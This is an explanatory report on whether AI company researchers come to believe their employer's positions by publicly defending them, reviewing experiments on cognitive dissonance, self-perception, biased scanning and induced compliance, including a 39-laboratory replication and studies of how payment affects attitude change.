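# Self-persuasion from publicly defending an employer's position

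## What self-persuasion is and five explanations of it

Self-persuasion is a change in a speaker's own beliefs or attitudes caused by arguing for a position. Psychologists have studied it since at least the early 1950s, usually by having students speak or write for one side of a question and then asking what they privately think. Economists began studying it later, using bargaining games, mock trials and sales tasks. The term applies whether the new belief is true or false.

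Advocacy is counterattitudinal when a person argues for a position they did not already hold, and proattitudinal when they did. Many of the classic experiments use counterattitudinal advocacy because attitude change is easier to see in someone who starts out disagreeing. People who speak for an employer are probably more often defending something they at least partly believe.

This report focuses on AI researchers who defend their company's decisions to release models or to train larger ones. No published study appears to have measured self-persuasion in them, so any claim about them is an inference from evidence about other people. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, found the effect in competitive debaters, but they describe even extending that finding to politicians and salespeople as partly speculation.

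### Four readings of a change of view

In an invented example, a researcher joins an AI company mildly in favour of its practice of releasing models early. Some months later, the company releases a new model, and the communications team asks the researcher to defend the decision on a podcast. The researcher spends a weekend preparing, does the interview well, and goes on to do several more. A year later, they believe the defence more firmly than when they first gave it.

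One possible explanation is self-persuasion, in which making the case changed the researcher's belief. On this explanation, if the company had sent a colleague to the podcast instead, the researcher would still think roughly what they thought on joining.

The researcher would most likely explain their stronger belief as honest learning. Over the year, the misuse that critics feared may not have appeared, or the researcher may have read internal test results that outsiders never see. On this account, the belief would have grown stronger even without any interviews.

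Selection affects who becomes a spokesperson. Companies have reason to pick people who already agree and whose agreement is growing, while doubters decline to speak or leave. Spokespeople would then believe the company's position more firmly than other staff, even if no interview had ever changed anyone's mind.

Or the researcher may have the same doubts as before and have learned to keep them private. A later section discusses this possibility, called preference falsification.

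These explanations can all be partly true of one person, but they have different consequences for a listener. If the researcher learned something, their testimony is better evidence than it was a year ago. If the company selected them, their belief may be well founded, but the public is hearing from a skewed sample of the staff. If the researcher persuaded themselves, they are sincere, but their sincerity is weaker evidence for their position than it seems.

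### What random assignment settles

Asking the researcher how they came to their view would not help much, because someone who learned from events and someone who persuaded themselves would give much the same account. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people a position to argue.

Suppose two hundred researchers were willing to speak, and half were randomly assigned to argue for early release and half to argue against it. The two groups would start with about the same average opinion, access to internal results and ambitions, and both would hear the same news during the year. If their private beliefs differed by the end, the side they argued would be the only systematic difference that could explain it. Selection could not explain the gap because the researchers' views did not determine which side they argued, and ordinary learning could not because both groups had the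 same chance to learn. Schwardmann and colleagues ran their study at debating tournaments because organisers there already assign sides at random.

People assigned a side in an experiment may suppose that the experimenter gave it to them because it is the better one. Schwardmann and colleagues point out that an open lottery removes this worry, since everyone can see that the draw carries no information. Companies do not assign positions by lottery. An employer's request for a defence may be a sign that well-informed colleagues think the decision was sound, and it is not irrational for a researcher to give that some weight.

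A subtler complication is that preparing a case turns up real arguments. Why should believing them count as anything other than learning? The answer depends on whether the speaker allows for having searched on one side only. Write *p* for the probability a person gives to some claim before preparing. If they update correctly, the average of what they might believe afterwards has to equal *p*:

E[belief after preparing] = *p*

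People who allow for having been told to argue one side should change their belief only if the arguments they find are better or worse than they expected, and across many people those changes should average out. So if a hundred people told to argue for release shift towards it on average, and a hundred told to argue against it shift the other way, some of them are not making that allowance. Schwardmann and colleagues conclude the same about their debaters, but leave open whether the failure is simply a mistake or is motivated.

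Random assignment alone doesn't stop speakers from hiding their doubts, so experimenters also need to ask for opinions in a way that gives speakers no reason to misreport them. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had an interviewer collect opinions as part of what appeared to be a separate departmental survey, without knowing which experimental condition each student had been in. Schwardmann and colleagues paid debaters for accurate estimates, so misreporting their beliefs to keep up appearances would cost them money.

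### Effect size

Researchers report the gap between two groups as an effect size, written *d*. It is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around their group's average. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, provides numbers for an example. Greenwald told 50 students at Ohio State University that they would be writing essays in favour of either general or specialised college education, with the side chosen arbitrarily. Before they wrote anything, the students recorded their own opinion on a scale from 0 to 20, where higher numbers favoured specialised education. Those expecting to argue for specialised education averaged 12.04, those expecting to argue for general education averaged 9.36, and the standard deviation was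 3.52:

*d* = (12.04 − 9.36) / 3.52 ≈ 0.76

That slightly overstates the effect, because 12 of the 25 students in the specialised group had favoured specialised education from the start, against 10 of the 25 in the other group. Comparing only students who began with the same opinion shrinks the gap to about 2.1 points and *d* to about 0.6. If opinions follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.6 means that the average member of one group is above about 73 percent of the other group.

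### Cognitive dissonance

The best-known explanation comes from the psychologist Leon Festinger, who proposed in 1957 that people feel discomfort when they hold thoughts that clash. Greenwald and Ronis (1978) quote his test, which is that two thoughts clash if, considering only those two, "the obverse of one element would follow from the other." If I believe the release was reckless, it follows that I would say so. I said the opposite, so my belief clashes with my knowledge of what I said.

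Festinger and Carlsmith set out the rest of the reasoning in steps. A person privately believes X and has publicly said "not X", and these two pieces of knowledge are dissonant. The person also knows why they said it: a payment, a threat, a superior's request. Those reasons fit well with having said "not X", and so they offset the clash. Call the sum of the clashing elements D and the sum of the fitting ones C. The total discomfort then depends on

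D / (D + C)

To take invented numbers, if a speaker has D = 4 and a weak excuse, C = 1, the ratio D/(D + C) is 0.8. With a strong excuse, C = 12, it falls to 0.25. One way to relieve the discomfort is to move the private opinion towards the public statement. Opinions should therefore shift most when the inducement was just large enough to get the person to make the statement, an idea known as insufficient justification. Festinger and Carlsmith tested it by paying students either $1 or $20 to praise a dull task, in an experiment discussed in a later section.

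The theory did not stand still. Greenwald and Ronis trace how later versions moved away from bare inconsistency and towards the protection of a person's self-image, with discomfort arising when people feel responsible for an outcome they did not want. That change makes free choice central. A researcher whose contract obliged them to appear on the podcast has an excuse, while one who could easily have declined has to live with having said yes. (A multi-laboratory replication has tested this claim about choice; the next section covers it.)

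Among AI staff, the theory applies most to employees who had serious doubts and were free to refuse but spoke anyway. It applies very little to contented employees who believed everything they said, because their statements didn't clash with their beliefs.

### Self-perception

Daryl Bem, another psychologist, thought self-persuasion could be explained without this discomfort. He argued that people often work out what they think as an onlooker would, by observing their own behaviour. The researcher remembers defending the release without being forced to, and concludes that they must be in favour of it. If somebody had paid them well for the appearance, they would attribute what they said to the money and would not treat it as evidence of their opinion.

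Self-perception and dissonance theory therefore make the same predictions about pay and choice, but for different reasons. Their predictions differ when speakers have their original opinion firmly in mind, because Bem's theory applies only to the extent that a person's inner evidence is "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". Greenwald (1975) describes this contrast. Suppose the researcher writes down their misgivings the evening before the interview. Dissonance theory predicts that their opinion will move further, because the note sharpens the clash between their misgivings and what they say. Self-perception theory predicts that it will move less, since the researcher can see from the note what they think and has less need to infer it from their own behaviour.

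Unlike dissonance, self-perception can also work on people who already agree, provided their agreement was vague. Many opinions about AI release policy are probably vague until people have to state them publicly. A new recruit who has never thought hard about the subject may form a definite position during a first media interview.

### Biased scanning

Irving Janis and colleagues proposed that improvising a speech persuades the speaker because it makes them rehearse the case and think up new arguments for it. According to Festinger and Carlsmith, Janis and Bert King found in experiments of 1954 and 1956 that people who improvised a speech against their own view moved further towards the speech's position than people who heard the speech or read a prepared text aloud. Festinger and Carlsmith judged the evidence for the proposed explanation "not altogether conclusive".

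The idea later became known as biased scanning. After accepting the assignment, the speaker searches memory for points on the assigned side and finds some, but never properly searches for points on the other side. The speaker then judges the question by the points that came to mind, which mostly favor the assigned side. This process doesn't require discomfort, an audience or even a speech.

Greenwald's essay experiment fits that last point, because the students' opinions had moved before they began writing, but it complicates the rest. Between receiving an assignment and giving a final opinion, the students judged ten one-sentence arguments as valid or invalid, five for each kind of education. Greenwald scored the judgments from −10 to +10. Among students expecting to defend their own view, the two camps were 7.95 points apart, with each accepting its own side's arguments and rejecting the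 other's. Among students expecting to argue against their own view, the camps were 1.70 points apart, a gap too small to distinguish from chance in groups of 10 and 13.

The people preparing to switch sides became roughly even-handed rather than biased towards the new side. Greenwald suggests that role playing may change minds largely because it gets people to consider opposing arguments fairly, which they don't usually do. An earlier version of the experiment produced a bigger effect, but its instructions encouraged students to rate arguments by how usable they were in the essay. Greenwald rewrote the instructions to stress objective merit, and the effect weakened but did not disappear.

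Most company spokespeople presumably resemble the students who were about to defend their own opinion, and those students judged the evidence one-sidedly. Some of that bias may have been their normal habit rather than an effect of the assignment, since Greenwald had earlier found that people usually favour arguments on their own side.

Biased scanning also contradicts dissonance theory about the effect of pay. If higher pay makes people search harder for arguments, it should change their minds more. *The Role of Biased Scanning in Counterattitudinal Advocacy* reports two experiments that tested this and found that pay affected neither which arguments people attended to nor how far their attitudes moved.

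### Shared reality with an audience

The explanations so far would work nearly as well for a speaker with no audience. E. Tory Higgins and colleagues proposed one that depends on the listener. In what they call audience tuning, people fit what they say to what their audience is known to think. They later remember and judge the subject in line with the tuned message, which is called the saying-is-believing effect. In the standard experiment, a student reads about someone who could be seen as either "independent" or "aloof", then describes that person to a listener who is said to like or dislike them. The student's later recall is biased in the same direction as the message.

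According to *Shared Reality* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine, 2009), self-persuasion happens because people want to share a view of the world with others. They want to feel connected and to be surer of what is true, and the second motive matters most when the facts are unclear. For the effect to occur, speakers have to sense that they and the other person share an attitude toward the same thing, not just that their words match. They also have to want the agreement for the right sort of reason and feel that the connection succeeded.

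When one of those conditions is missing, speakers still tune the message to the listener, but their memory doesn't shift to match it. This happened when experimenters paid people to please the listener, bluntly told them to adapt, or gave them a listener from an out-group. It also happened when speakers learned afterwards that the listener had failed to work out whom they were describing.

Echterhoff and colleagues use these results to argue against dissonance. Pay and blunt instructions would also reduce dissonance, so those results fit both theories. But under dissonance theory, a failed message should increase the discomfort and produce a larger change, because the failure is an unwelcome consequence of a distortion the speaker chose. Adapting to a group one rejects should also cause more discomfort than adapting to one's own. The effect vanished in both cases. The failure result is also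 hard to explain with Bem's theory, since feedback that arrives after the message cannot have been the reason for giving it. The effect did vary with how much speakers trusted the listener's judgment.

On this account, I would expect the same researcher's view to drift after a warm conversation with a host they respect, but hardly at all after tough questioning by a legislator they distrust. However, the evidence comes from quite different situations. Most of these experiments measured people's memory of a stranger described in a short text, and a view on release policy is harder to change.

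### Self-deception and reasoning as argument

The remaining explanation is evolutionary. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) argues that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A conscious liar gives off signs of lying, has to keep two versions of the story in mind, and faces anger if caught. Someone who believes the story avoids these signs and this mental effort, and can plead sincerity if the story turns out to be false. Self-deception also lets people show more confidence than the facts warrant, which brings social rewards. On this view, a spokesperson's growing conviction helps them persuade others.

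Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, reach a similar conclusion without appealing to deception. They propose that the function of human reasoning is to devise and evaluate arguments meant to persuade. On this account, people readily produce reasons for their own side and are sometimes convinced by them. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, replies that even if reasoning began this way, people came to use it for reflection and for weighing consequential decisions. If Evans is right, speakers are able to resist being persuaded by their own arguments, though they may not be inclined to.

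The two theories differ on whether conviction is a tool for persuading others or a by-product, which is hard to observe. Van der Weele and Schwardmann, writing on the blog *Imperfect Cognitions*, describe an experiment that tested the first possibility. People took an intelligence test, and only some then learned that they could later earn money by convincing evaluators they had done well. When both groups bet on their own scores, those who knew about this opportunity were more confident, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Confidence that the experimenters had raised artificially also made people more persuasive. Von Hippel and Trivers would expect both results, since people became more confident before trying to persuade anyone, and confidence helped them persuade. But the experiment concerns people's opinions of their own ability, and vanity already inclines people to overrate that. The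 paper on the later debating study acknowledges that the study could not tell the two theories apart.

### What each explanation predicts

Dissonance is less likely than biased scanning or self-deception to explain self-persuasion in a salaried researcher who already supports company policy. Evidence that self-persuasion requires a reluctant, underpaid speaker would therefore suggest that it doesn't affect most AI company staff, while evidence that one-sided preparation is enough would make an effect on them more plausible.

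In the table, "more" and "less" mean more or less movement towards the position the speaker argued. Predictions in plain type were stated by theorists or experimenters, or follow directly from their accounts of pay and choice. Those in italics are looser inferences. Mercier and Sperber's version would mostly match the row for biased scanning, since in it, too, people persuade themselves by producing arguments.

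| Explanation | High pay | Free choice to speak | Public setting | Speaker already agrees | Hostile audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | Less | More | *More, because a public statement is hard to take back* | *Little or none, unless the speaker overstates the case or regrets the result* | *More, because rejection adds to the discomfort* |
| Self-perception | Less | More | *No difference, unless the occasion explains the words* | *Some if the view was vague, little if it was clear* | *More, if the speaker expected hostility and spoke anyway* |
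| Biased scanning | More, through a harder search for arguments | *More, if willing speakers search harder* | *More, if publicity brings more preparation* | *More, if preparation turns up new arguments* | *Unclear: objections prompt rebuttals but also supply the other side's case* |
| Shared reality | Little or none, if money is the reason for fitting the message | More than under blunt instruction | Depends on how far the speaker trusts the audience | *More certainty, with little change in the view itself* | Little or none with an out-group or a failed message |
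| Self-deception to persuade others | *More, if the pay rewards success in persuading* | *No clear prediction* | *More, with more people watching for insincerity* | *More confidence than the evidence warrants* | *More, because sceptics look harder for signs of doubt* |

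## Experiments on arguing against one's own view

### Speaking, listening and reading aloud

Irving Janis and Bert King suspected, from what often happened to debaters who had to take a side they disagreed with, that speaking for a position changes people more than hearing it does. They published an experiment on this in 1954. According to Joseph's 1970 master's thesis, *Effects of Emotional Role-Playing in Modifying Study Habits and Attitude*, they first asked people to predict how many commercial cinemas would be open in three years, how much meat would be available that year, and when somebody would find a cure for the common cold. About a month later, some of these people had to present a persuasive case on these topics to others, while a control group took in the same case passively.

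The speakers' forecasts about cinemas and meat moved significantly further than the controls'. Both groups' estimates for the cold cure moved by about the same amount, but speakers whose estimates had shifted tended to be more confident in them. Few people have strong feelings about the number of cinemas, so the experiment is a poor guide to what happens when someone argues against a moral conviction. It is probably a better guide to forecasts, such as how soon an AI system will reach some level of ability.

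Speakers attend more closely to the material than listeners do, may enjoy having performed well, and have to think of things to say. Janis and King's second experiment, in 1956, isolated the effect of having to think of things to say. Festinger and Carlsmith report that people who improvised a speech changed their opinions more than people who read a prepared one aloud and concentrated only on delivery. Both groups spoke aloud, so speaking aloud could not explain the difference.

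King and Janis thought improvising might work by quieting the objections people normally raise silently to a persuasive message. Greenwald listed another promising explanation, that people who make up their own arguments may tailor them to what they find convincing.

Little (1972), in *Counterargumentation Inhibition as a Mediator of the Role-Playing--Attitude-Change Relationship*, tested the idea that role-playing changes attitudes by inhibiting counterarguments. Two experiments, one with speeches and one with letters, gave it little support. Students who improvised tended to think of more counterarguments than students who only read the material, and overall their attitudes changed no more. Improvising changed attitudes more than reading did only among students whom Little had explicitly told to look for counterarguments. Little suggested that improvising may have its extra effect only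 when the person asking for the speech seems well-meaning. Sarup (1981), in *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change*, found that improvising changed attitudes more than passive exposure did on an important issue but not on an unimportant one.

Improvising an argument persuades speakers more than reading a script does, but only in some settings. If Janis and King were right, a long podcast interview should affect a company researcher's views more than reading out a statement from the communications team, because in the interview the researcher has to find their own words.

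### The free-choice experiment

Dissonance researchers used much the same situation, but they were less interested in how people composed an argument than in what excuse people had for making it. In their method, called induced compliance, researchers get people to argue against their own view and then measure their attitude. Early experimenters varied the excuse by varying the pay, as Festinger and Carlsmith did by paying people either $1 or $20. Later experimenters mostly varied how free people felt to refuse.

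In a typical version, a student hears that a university committee is considering an unpopular policy, such as higher tuition fees, and wants arguments in favour of it. In the low-choice condition, the experimenter tells the student to write them. In the high-choice condition, the experimenter stresses that writing is voluntary and waits for the student to agree. Dissonance theory predicts that students who agreed freely will shift further towards supporting the policy, because they have less excuse for having argued for it.

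Croyle and Cooper's 1983 experiment was better designed than most. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. Croyle and Cooper recruited 30 students who opposed banning alcohol on campus, having measured their attitudes one to three weeks earlier. Ten wrote in favour of a ban after being told they could refuse, ten wrote in favour of it on instruction, and ten freely wrote against it. The first group's attitudes changed more than those of the other two, with an effect size of *d* = 2.40.

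That is enormous. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average student in the first group changed more than about 99 percent of the students in the comparison groups. Two meta-analyses of induced-compliance experiments put the average effect at 0.81 and 0.51, and even those figures may be too high because the experiments were so small. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, surveyed 104 of them and found an average of 16.66 people per condition. When an experimenter compares two groups of *n* people, the smallest difference that reaches conventional statistical significance is about

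*d* = *t* × √(2/*n*)

where *t* is a little over 2 for groups of this size. For 17 people per group, this comes to about 0.70, and for 10 people per group to about 0.94. If the true effect were 0.3, an experimenter with 17 people per group could get a significant result only by overestimating the effect more than twofold. Results that fell short were less likely to reach a journal. Sleegers and colleagues infer that there is probably a store of unpublished failures, and they found that none of the 104 experimenters had registered their predictions in advance.

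### The 39-laboratory replication

Vaidis and colleagues repeated Croyle and Cooper's experiment with some improvements and far more people, recruiting 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Reviewers approved the design and main analyses before anyone collected data.

At 37 of the laboratories, students first gave their opinions on several university policies, usually online and at least a week before the main session. They rated each policy from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). In nearly every laboratory the policy being studied was a rise in tuition fees, but the team in Bergen used harder exams and the team in Tehran used classes at 6 a.m.

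In the main session, students sat at computers in cubicles and read that a committee was looking into the policy. Vaidis and colleagues randomly assigned each session to one of three conditions. Students in the first wrote arguments for the fee rise after the experimenter reminded them that they could decline. They also signed a form confirming they would get their payment or course credit either way. Students in the second wrote the same kind of essay on instruction. Those in the third were free to decline and wrote a neutral essay suggesting other topics for future committees to study. Everyone had up to five minutes to write, and then rated the fee rise again.

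The neutral essay was one of the improvements, because Croyle and Cooper's third group had argued for its own side, which can strengthen a view. A group instructed to argue against its own view is also an imperfect baseline, because its members still contradict themselves, even though the instruction gives them more justification for doing so.

The main analysis by Vaidis and colleagues included students who disobeyed the instructions. Earlier experimenters usually dropped anyone who refused or who slipped in an argument for their own side, which could remove around a fifth of a group. People with the strongest opinions are the most likely to disobey and the least likely to change their minds. Dropping them leaves a more persuadable group and can make an effect appear where there is none.

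After other exclusions, mainly of students who had guessed the study's purpose or did not expect to be at the same university the next year, the main analyses covered the final attitudes of 3,822 students and the changes in attitude of 2,724. The reminder about choice made students feel freer to decline. On a nine-point scale of this feeling, students with a choice who wrote for the policy averaged 6.50, and those instructed to write averaged 4.44.

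The next table gives the average ratings. The changes don't always equal the difference between the two attitude columns, because some students completed only the second rating.

| Condition | Attitude before (1–9) | Attitude after (1–9) | Change | Uncomfortable (1–5) | Conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice, essay for the policy | 1.60 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 2.13 | 2.61 |
| On instruction, essay for the policy | 1.66 | 2.66 | 0.97 | 2.16 | 2.66 |
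| Free choice, neutral essay | 1.62 | 2.14 | 0.47 | 1.87 | 1.89 |

Free choice made no detectable difference. Of the two groups that argued for the policy, the free-choice group ended up very slightly less favourable to it (*d* = −0.03, 95 percent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). This interval excludes effects close to the size of those in the older literature.

Writing against one's own view did make a difference. Compared with the neutral group, students who had freely argued for the policy were more favourable to it afterwards (*d* = 0.26) and had changed more (*d* = 0.31). In scale points, the two comparisons of change are

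effect of the essay = 1.00 − 0.47 = 0.53

effect of free choice = 1.00 − 0.97 = 0.03

Individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the effect size was 0.53 / 1.7, or 0.31, which means the average essay writer moved further than about 62 percent of the neutral group.

The neutral group's support for higher fees also rose, by nearly half a point, although its members had written nothing in favour of them. This might be because they had started close to the bottom of the scale, where there is more room to go up than down, or because they had just read that the university was considering the rise. Without this group, a before-and-after comparison would have made the essay's effect look almost twice as large as it was.

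Writing an essay in favour of the policy made students slightly less opposed to it, but they remained firmly against it. They averaged 2.60 on a scale with a midpoint of 5.

Excluding the students who had disobeyed the instructions made little difference to the results, as did averaging four attitude questions instead of using one. The results also did not differ significantly between laboratories.

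### Discomfort did not account for the change

Vaidis and colleagues also asked students how they had felt while writing. As the table shows, both groups that argued for the policy reported more discomfort and considerably more conflict than the neutral group. Being free to refuse made no difference to either feeling.

The gap between the essay group and the neutral group on the final attitude rating was 0.46 points before any adjustment, 0.51 after statistically adjusting for discomfort and 0.63 after adjusting for conflict. If discomfort had caused the change in attitude, adjusting for it should have shrunk the gap by removing the part that discomfort produced. Students who felt more discomfort should also generally have moved further, but among those who had freely argued for the policy, each extra point of discomfort went with an attitude 0.28 points less favourable.

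The simplest explanation is that the students who hated the idea of higher fees most disliked writing the essay and changed their minds least. But a dissonance theorist could answer that students reported their feelings after giving their opinion, so those who had changed their minds might already have relieved their discomfort and remembered less of it. Vaidis and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which pattern the theory predicts and that they had not designed the experiment to settle it. Their data neither support discomfort as a cause nor rule it out.

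### Criticism and reply

In a published commentary, Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones noted that students who wrote on instruction, the low-choice group, had rated their freedom to choose at 4.44, near the middle of the scale. These students may therefore have felt free enough to experience dissonance themselves. In that case, both groups would have changed their minds for the same reason, and comparing them would reveal nothing. Sleegers and colleagues compared this rating with those reported in 61 earlier experiments. The replication's rating was high, but in nine of those experiments the low-choice group had felt even freer, and the experimenters had interpreted their results as support for dissonance theory.

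Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling rather than by experimental condition. Students who had argued for the policy shifted towards it only if they reported high freedom of choice. Pauer and colleagues see this as consistent with the original theory.

This reanalysis loses the advantage of random assignment, however. Sleegers and colleagues note that students with strong opinions may feel less free while writing against them and also be less likely to change, so feeling free would be correlated with attitude change even if it had no effect. People who generally feel in control of their lives might also feel freer to revise their opinions. The reanalysis also found that students in the neutral group who felt freer moved less, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain. In the random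 comparison, which avoids these problems, the reminder raised students' sense of freedom by about two points on a nine-point scale, and their attitudes moved by an extra 0.03.

The critics' other objections were more speculative. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones suggested that students had blamed their unease on the pandemic or on a nervous experimenter, that the essays were too long, and that an unrelated task at the start had made the topic seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues replied that if students had blamed the pandemic, the effect of writing the essay should also have disappeared, and it did not. They also doubted that anyone would have mentioned the pandemic if the experiment had worked. They argued that if an unrelated task were enough to prevent dissonance, the theory would rarely apply to ordinary life, because people outside laboratories are almost always doing something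 else beforehand.

They do accept that the free-choice ratings justify some scepticism about their result. Free choice may matter only below some threshold, and few students in the replication may have felt constrained enough to fall below it. A study with more than two levels of choice could test this. But even if the critics are right, a plain instruction from the person in charge left students feeling free enough to change their minds. An AI company's request that a researcher give an interview probably leaves about as much freedom, so either way, being asked by an employer may offer little protection against self-persuasion.

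Nobody appears to have published a completed reanalysis in 2025 or 2026 that changes these conclusions. Vaidis and colleagues initially released only a third of their data and promised the rest within four years of publication. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* is a registered plan to use the data to test whether the effect is stronger in more individualistic countries and in people who see themselves as more independent. Its abstract still has blanks where the results will go. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, an online index of replication studies, lists no attempt to repeat Vaidis and colleagues' experiment.

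### Free choice and producing arguments as causes

The claim that dissonance under free choice causes the change is now poorly supported. The only large, preregistered test among the experiments that Sleegers and colleagues surveyed found no effect, and the older experiments that did find one used groups too small to measure an effect of realistic size. Sleegers and colleagues stress that they tested one experimental method and that other methods could still provide good evidence, so these results do not refute dissonance theory as a whole.

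The results are less of a problem for Festinger's original version of the theory, which centred on inconsistency rather than free choice. In the Association for Psychological Science's news summary, *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says that the effect of the essay "tends to support the core hypothesis" of the theory. But biased scanning predicts the same effect, because the students who argued for higher fees, unlike the neutral group, had also spent several minutes thinking of reasons why higher fees might be a good idea.

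The claim that producing arguments causes the change therefore fits the replication at least as well, and it also fits Janis and King's finding that improvising changes opinions more than reading aloud. It is still unproven. Vaidis and colleagues had no group that read arguments for higher fees without writing any, so they could not test whether people have to think up the arguments themselves. They also had no group arguing for a policy on which its members had no opinion, which would have shown whether arguing changes opinions even when people aren't contradicting themselves. Little's experiments count somewhat against the claim, and in Greenwald's the students' opinions had shifted before they wrote anything.

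Vaidis and colleagues also think their results are evidence against Bem's self-perception theory, because the essay writers felt discomfort and the theory doesn't include it. This argument is weak, because students may well have felt uncomfortable while writing and then worked out their opinion from what they had written, especially as discomfort did not account for the change in their attitudes.

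The second claim matters more for AI company staff, because every spokesperson makes a one-sided case, whatever they believed beforehand. However, these students all argued for a policy that most of them opposed, so the replication does not show how much the views of someone who already agrees will shift.

### Experimenter demand and how long the effect lasts

Students might have rated higher fees more favourably without changing their minds, because they picked up cues that someone wanted them to. Psychologists call such cues experimenter demand. Vaidis and colleagues took some precautions against it. Students worked alone at a computer, three raters looked for anyone who had guessed the study's purpose, and experimenters did not know which of the free-choice students were writing in favour of the policy.

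These precautions limit what an experimenter could give away, but the essay instructions were also a strong cue. The students read that a committee wanted arguments for higher fees, wrote some, and then immediately rated higher fees on the same computer. A student who had just written three paragraphs in favour might feel awkward about choosing the most hostile answer and pick a 2 or a 3 instead. Such demand effects would raise ratings equally in both essay groups, whether or not the students had been free to refuse, which is the pattern Vaidis and colleagues found. They could plausibly produce an average shift of half a point.

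Festinger and Carlsmith's separate survey and the debating study's payments for accuracy were stronger safeguards against demand, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want. The multi-laboratory replication used neither, so demand may explain some or all of the effect it still found.

Vaidis and colleagues measured attitudes only once, right after the essay, as most dissonance researchers have done. A second rating days later, in an unrelated survey, would have tested whether the change lasted and whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Janis and King also took their final measurement at the end of the session.

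Older evidence suggests that the effect can last. Little cites studies by Elms (1966), Watts (1967), and Mann and Janis (1968) in which people who had played an active role kept their new attitudes longer than people who had only listened or read. But some research from that period used a much more emotional task than writing an essay. In Janis and Mann's 1965 experiment, as Joseph describes it, people played a role meant to stop them from dismissing the dangers of smoking as remote. Afterwards, they changed their smoking habits more than people who had listened to a recording of such a session. Acting out a frightening scene may have a more lasting effect than writing a short essay on tuition fees.

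A company spokesperson's situation differs from both because they may give the same defence many times over several months, with colleagues and critics responding in between. Even a small shift in their view that faded within days could therefore return with each interview.

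## Whether high pay weakens or strengthens the effect

Curi reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026) that AI companies' competition for staff in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most elite researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Dissonance theory implies that such high pay should protect researchers from self-persuasion, because it gives them an obvious reason for what they say. Several experiments suggest instead that payment draws people towards the view it rewards.

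### The $1 and $20 experiment

Festinger and Carlsmith first had 71 male students at Stanford University do two boring tasks for half an hour each. In the first, each student repeatedly filled and emptied a tray of spools with one hand. In the second, he turned 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time while the experimenter sat nearby with a stopwatch and took notes.

The experimenter then explained, falsely, that the study compared people who knew nothing about the tasks with people who had heard beforehand that they were fun. The experimenter also claimed that the assistant who usually gave the good report could not come that day. Acting somewhat embarrassed, the experimenter offered the student either $1 or $20 (over $200 in today's money) to stand in and to be on call in future. The student then met a young woman posing as the next participant. When she mentioned that a friend had found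 the experiment boring, most students assured her that it was very interesting. A control group did the tasks but never met her.

Afterwards an interviewer asked how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The control group averaged −0.45, the $20 group −0.05 and the $1 group +1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith report a *t* of 2.22 for the difference between the two paid groups, which had 20 students each, so the effect size is

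*d* = 2.22 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.70

With groups that small, a result below about 0.64 would not have been statistically significant, and the most famous result in this literature was only just above that threshold.

The students paid $1 changed their opinions more, as insufficient justification predicts. The same idea applies to a researcher who privately doubts a release and earns millions a year. If they see the money as their reason for publicly defending the release, they can keep their doubts, which would make them insincere but not self-deceived.

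One early objection was that the students paid $1 might have worked harder at the lie and so convinced themselves. Festinger and Carlsmith had secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters who did not know each student's pay scored the recordings for content, persuasiveness and time spent on the subject. The students paid $20 scored slightly higher on every measure, which counts against the objection.

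The exclusions are more troubling. Festinger and Carlsmith dropped seven students from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. These included two $1 students who told the woman the truth and three students, from both groups, who refused the job. Dropping a larger number of resistant students from one group than from the other could inflate that group's average. If all eleven had rated the tasks as the control group did, the gap between the paid groups would still have been about 1.0 points, down from 1.4.

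### When larger payments changed minds more

The psychologist Milton Rosenberg suspected that $20 had looked like a bribe, and that students had refused to change their attitudes to show their independence. In his own 1965 experiment, larger payments produced more attitude change. Two studies by Irving Janis and colleagues that year also failed to reproduce Festinger and Carlsmith's result.

Linder, Cooper and Jones (1967), in *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude*, suspected that Rosenberg's procedure had left students feeling committed before they learned how much they would be paid. Larger payments again changed attitudes more when they copied the procedure closely, but smaller payments changed attitudes more when they altered it so that students could realistically still refuse. On their account, a payment can serve as an excuse for defending a position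 only if people can weigh it before agreeing. If they learn about it after they are committed, it works as a reward, and they come to like the position they were rewarded for defending.

Carlsmith, Collins and Helmreich (1966) paid male high school students $0.50, $1.50 or $5 to praise a dull task. Smaller payments did more to improve the students' own opinion of the task when they praised it to someone face to face, while larger payments did more when they wrote an anonymous essay.

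*Studies in Forced Compliance* (Helmreich and Collins, 1968) reports the experiment that most resembles a podcast. The researchers offered 66 male students at the University of Texas, all strongly opposed to government control of family size, $0.50 or $2.50 to record arguments in favour of it. Some made an anonymous audio tape. Others made a video in which they gave their name, home town and course. Of those on video, some expected to record a second tape explaining themselves, and the rest agreed to tell nobody their real opinion until the end of the semester.

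On video, the smaller payment changed attitudes more, whether or not students could explain themselves afterwards. Students who got $0.50 and could not retract moved from 2 or below to about 19 on a scale from 0 to 30, while those who got $2.50 for the same recording ended near 8, judging from the published statistics. On the anonymous tape, the larger payment changed attitudes slightly more, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

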